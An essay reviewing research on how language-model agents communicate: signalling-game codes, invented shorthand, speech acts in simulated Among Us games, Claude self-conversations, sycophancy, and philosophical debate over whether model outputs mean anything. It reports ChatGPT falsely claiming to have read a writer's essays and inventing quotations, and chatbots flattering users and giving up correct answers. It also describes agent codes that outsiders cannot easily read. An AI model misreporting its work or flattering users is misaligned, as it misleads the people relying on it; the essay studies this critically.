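The agents in those experiments started with symbols that meant nothing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of human writing, and they normally talk to each other in English or another human language. An interpreter therefore starts with a reading of every message and has to find out whether the agents' behaviour fits it.

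A chatbot's statement can be clear to anyone who speaks English and still be no guide to what the chatbot is doing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised her writing and assured her that it was reading "every word". She grew suspicious, checked the lines it quoted and found that she had never written them. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays.

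Two agents can also read the same English sentence differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols, the sets of rules by which agents exchange messages and use tools. Most handle delivery and format well but offer little help in checking that both agents understand a request the same way. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the message arrives intact, but nothing in the protocol prompts the second agent to ask whether the sender means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. A human travel agent would ask, and the question would also help an outside interpreter by showing which readings the responder thinks are open. If the responder just books a ticket, the interpreter learns how it read the message but not what the sender wanted.

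### Codes built from arbitrary tokens

Researchers can study what language models do without inherited words. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a signalling game for 200 rounds. The game used eight objects, which varied in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender also saw which one was the target. The sender then sent a short string of letters, the receiver picked an object, and both learned the right answer. A receiver guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

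The models' internal settings never changed, so the agents could improve only through what they remembered. All of them saw a record of the last 20 rounds. Talebirad and colleagues varied what else the agents had, and ran each design three times with 27 possible messages.

| What the agents had besides the last 20 rounds | Correct in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| A public table of messages that had worked | 83% |
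| Nothing | 66% |
| A private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| A private list with ten slots, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list and a note for general rules | 46% |

With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87 percent and pairs without them 75 percent. With exactly eight messages for eight objects, both kinds averaged 54 percent, and most runs either went fairly well or got stuck early. If the sender used one message for two objects, the pair could fix this only by agreeing on the unused message, which they rarely did. There were few runs, so the ranking of the memory designs is uncertain.

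A pair could also do quite well with a very incomplete code. In the pairs that had only the last 20 rounds, three-quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. Suppose that a sender reports colour and shape but never size. Each of its four messages then fits two objects. The target's double is among the other three candidates in 3 rounds out of 7, and the receiver has to guess between the two. It still succeeds in

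1 − (3/7 × ½) = 11/14,

or 79 percent of rounds. An interpreter who saw this success rate might go looking for a word for "large" that didn't exist.

An outsider could have learned much of the code by watching which object the receiver picked after each message. Because the response was itself a choice of object, the outsider would not have had to work out which state an act suited. Talebirad and colleagues found that in runs where messages carried more information about the target, they also tended to carry more about the receiver's choice, with a correlation of 0.87.

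He could also have read the agents' notebooks, which were in English. One sender wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" and added that it would mention size only when necessary. The receiver had no such rule and kept a list of whole messages, yet the pair succeeded 88 percent of the time. So the sender's notebook did not describe how the receiver understood the code.

These notes are a little like the thought log that Chalmers proposed, except that the agent writes them itself and may not keep to them. Some senders reassigned a message to a different object partway through a run, which made the receiver's experience with that message useless. By about round 30, the notes meant for general rules had stopped changing and contained only reminders of the agents' instructions.

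In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) paired models from different companies, because two copies of one model might find a code easily if they process text the same way. The sender was given a string of letters and described it in a message made of two symbols. The receiver had to pick the right string from a set of candidates, and both were told only whether the choice was correct. Each agent had a separate program that used that agent's results to rewrite its *prompt*, the text that instructs the model.

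In the first game, the objects were strings of four letters, each with eight possible values, and messages had twelve symbols. The pairs found codes that used three symbols for each letter. These codes worked for strings that had never appeared in the game. They also worked when Anand and colleagues removed the record of recent rounds, so the prompts must have contained the codes.

The second game used strings of three letters, each with six possible values, and messages of eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take three symbols per letter, or nine in total, which is one too many. The 216 possible strings still fit within the 256 possible messages if the sender treats the letters as digits of a base-six number and writes that number in binary. At first the pairs did little better than chance. In some runs, they found this code after Anand and colleagues penalised the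 sender for using one message for several strings, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised the sender first.

Such a code would be hard to work out by comparing messages. If the letters stand for the digits 3, 3 and 1, the number is 3 × 36 + 3 × 6 + 1 = 127, which is 01111111 in binary. Changing the last digit to 2 gives 128, or 10000000, so changing one letter changes every symbol in the message. A program that looks for positions tied to particular features, as Vanderplaetse and colleagues' does, would find little here. Someone with access to the prompts could read the rule there, and would have more reason to trust it than to trust a notebook, because successful pairs could communicate from their prompts alone.

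### Inventing shorthand

In most uses, models are free to communicate in English, but they can still depart from it. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that can process both pictures and text. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to find it. When the researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to invent a concise language, pairs identified 89 percent of flags from descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79 percent for ordinary English of that length.

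Other receivers got the same kind of shorthand without being told it was shorthand. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for flags and 30 to 40 points lower for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Reading the messages as plain English therefore recovered part of their content, and how much depended on the subject. GPT-4o also coined words when it had to describe a picture in a single ordinary word. A person could guess what a photograph described as "Surfdog" shows, but not what "Varok" and "Zylo", which GPT-4o used for the simple shapes, refer to.

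### Sorting what agents say by type

In other experiments, the models argue in ordinary sentences and then act. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to complete, and the rest are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

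The researchers sorted nearly 35,000 utterances using *speech act theory*, which classifies an utterance by what the speaker does in making it. A *directive* tries to get the hearer to do something ("Let's all check Electrical next"). A *representative* commits the speaker to the truth of a claim ("I saw Red in Storage right before the report"). The other categories are promises, expressions of feeling, and declarations, which bring about what they announce. The researchers classified about 98 percent of the utterances as directives and none as declarations. Representatives made up 1.7 percent of what impostors said and 0.5 percent of what crewmates said.

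These labels don't settle the old question of whether signals are reports or commands, because they are based on wording. Gemini, Google's language model, read each utterance and applied the definitions without using what the other players did next. In a meeting about whom to eject, "I saw Red in Storage" may well be an attempt to get votes against Red, and we could tell only from the votes whether it worked.

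The labels are also less reliable than the 98 percent figure for directives suggests. Two people labelled a sample of 50 utterances and agreed on 72 percent of them, and Gemini agreed with people equally often. When Gemini labelled the full set three times, only 41 percent of the utterances got the same label every time. For the other 59 percent to vary, at least one run must have labelled about a fifth or more of the utterances as something other than directives. The near-absence of reports may be due in good part to how the researchers combined the labels.

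Milkowski and Weninger examined effects separately, using correlations. Crews won somewhat more often in games with a higher share of directives. Crews that ejected more players also won more, but how often the players met and how long they talked had almost no correlation with winning. In a separate classification of deceptive speech, 91 percent was *equivocation*, vague talk that misleads without being strictly false, and 2 percent was outright falsehood. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, but those games may have had more meetings to equivocate in. No form of deception predicted who won.

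These records can't show whether an accusation changed votes or only voiced a suspicion everybody already had. A researcher could measure an accusation's causal influence by, for example, changing "I saw Red in Storage" to "I saw Blue in Storage" just before a vote and seeing whether votes moved from Red to Blue. This test suits language models well because the researcher can restart them from the same transcript as often as necessary. Milkowski and Weninger did not alter messages in this way, and neither did Carmeli and colleagues, who kept the message the same and changed what the receiver knew about the language.

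### Two copies of one model

Some conversations between models never lead to an act such as a vote. For its Claude 4 system card, a report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and told them little except that they could do as they liked. In at least 90 percent of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual themes, and by the thirtieth turn many were exchanging emoji, Sanskrit words or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in an average conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

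Conversations between newer models end differently. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports the mystical ending in 32 percent of conversations between instances of Opus 4.1 and in none from the Claude 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often finished by trading single emoji, and 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary, gives the set-up as 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. It reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations, while Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether what it said was a performance.

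Near the end of the published excerpts, the two instances often repeat each other closely. For example, one sends folded hands and "Namaste", and the other sends them back. An interpreter could learn nothing from a copy about what the original meant, and he can't be sure that the reply is a copy. Both instances are the same model with nearly the same conversation in context, so the second might have written "Namaste" even if the first hadn't.

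In another experiment in the 2026 card, someone repeatedly sends Mythos Preview the word "hi". For about seven turns it comments on the repetition. Then it replies with fun facts or serial stories that it builds up over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually its replies shrink to one or two emoji or to "hi". The other party never sent an emoji, so the model can start using them without copying its partner. This makes it less likely that a bare emoji late in a conversation between two instances has a meaning that the pair worked out together.

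Some symbols get their meaning from earlier in a conversation. Two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and chose a turtle as the image for taking a stand without finding firm ground. Later, while they were trying to say goodbye, one of them sent just a turtle. An outsider who had read only the last few turns would not have known why.

Two turns earlier, the same instance had said that it would send no more echoes and would let the next symbol be the last word. If this was a promise, the instance broke it. But a model may have no way to stop replying in a conversation that runs for a fixed number of turns, and Opus 4 sometimes wrote the word "silence" in brackets. When Anthropic let instances of Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. In those conversations, the instances said farewell and then left, which is the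 kind of evidence an interpreter needs to learn what a farewell means.

Asking the model is less useful, because its answer is more text from the same source, which an observer would also have to interpret. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked what it made of them, it expressed wonder and said the conversations seemed to serve things it valued.

### Agreeing with the person

Models also echo people, which causes more trouble when they echo opinions than when they echo wording. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe or want. Stone and Stojnić summarise a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that many chatbots praised work more when the user was invested in it, often repeated users' mistakes, and frequently gave up correct answers when challenged. Training contributes to sycophancy because it rewards replies that people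 rate highly, and people often like to be told they are right.

Quine's linguist relied on a speaker whose answers to "Gavagai?" depended on whether there was a rabbit. If the answers depend on what the linguist hopes to hear, he will confirm every translation he tries. Partial sycophancy does nearly as much harm. Suppose half of a user's opinions are true, and a model agrees with 95 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones. The model's agreement then raises the chance that the user is right from 50 percent to only 61 percent (0.95/(0.95 + 0.60)).

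Stone and Stojnić imagine a subtler case. A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. The chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Because the chatbot says "yes" either way, the word carries no information, but the rest of the sentence gives the right answer. An interpreter can separate the two parts by asking the same question twice, once with each opinion, and comparing the answers.

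How much a model echoes may depend on the model and on what it could echo, such as a user's mood or opinions. *Model Welfare Assessment*, another online summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview does not take on the mood of distressed users, but a model could stay calm and still agree with everything a user says. Anthropic's word and emoji counts don't measure echoing because they cover whole conversations. Measuring it would require comparing each reply with the message just before it, and then with messages from other conversations on the same subject.

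### Whether a model's words need an intention behind them

All this assumes that a chatbot's sentence has a meaning, which the chatbot's behaviour may or may not fit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and similar attitudes, and that language models have no attitudes of the right kind, so their outputs mean nothing.

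One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples bears on interpreting signals by the responses they elicit. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said is false. If so, her hearers' unanimous response does not settle what her sentence meant.

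Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots are useful because we pretend that their output means something. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, we could read it as one while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. When a chatbot produces the sentence "A bat is a mammal that can fly", we choose the reading from which we are likely to learn something. A photocopy of a book differs from chatbot output because it preserves what an author meant.

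Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, agrees that models have no communicative intentions but rejects the conclusion. If somebody scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper with no wish to inform anyone, a passer-by can still treat it as information about the weather and take a coat. On Leighton's account, words get their content from a practice in which people rely on them, challenge them and correct them. For example, when a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model changes its answer and the conversation continues.

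Leighton argues that we are entitled to treat a statement as being about the world only if others can challenge it, the speaker would have to withdraw it on finding it wrong, and observation or a failed plan can show that it is wrong. For example, someone who says a train will arrive at three o'clock has to take that back if it doesn't. So words don't simply mean whatever people take them to mean. Leighton adds that models are sensitive to such norms without being responsible to them. A model will apologise for calling Sydney the capital of Australia but may repeat the mistake in the next conversation, because it never took on a commitment.

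In their best argument against views of this kind, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. They suppose that its writings have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English and produce the same sentences, so nothing in the model determines which language it is using. This seems right, and Wiske's copied cards left all 24 codes equally likely for the same reason. But the users of the two models would behave differently. If "rain" means sunshine in English*, its speakers will read a forecast of "rain" and leave their coats at home. The argument shows that the model's text does not fix the meaning, but its users still might.

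Stone and Stojnić take a third position. They think that words have their meanings in a public language, whatever the speaker has in mind. In their example, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to get her medication at six o'clock. It is now five, but his watch stopped at four. He looks at it, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Stone and Stojnić argue that it would be bizarre to tell her the instructions had no meaning because they didn't match what he intended.

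The example shows that what a sentence means can differ from what its speaker has in mind. It is weaker evidence that a sentence can have a meaning with no intention behind it, since the doctor did intend to speak English and to tell the nurse something. Guinzburg's conversation gives Stone and Stojnić a better argument. We want to say that ChatGPT's claim to have read her essays was false, and a meaningless string of letters can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the claim is false on the reading we pretend it has, but then someone deciding whether to rely on the claim would use that pretended reading just as they would use a real meaning.

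The choice of theory matters most to an interpreter when the signals are new. A public language can give "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a meaning before anyone responds to it, but it gives none to the letters A and D in Talebirad and colleagues' game. Leighton's conditions fit those letters fairly well, because the agents rely on them and the game reveals every mistake. The conditions don't fit the spirals that two instances of Opus 4 sent each other, because nothing that happened afterwards could have shown that either instance had sent the wrong one.
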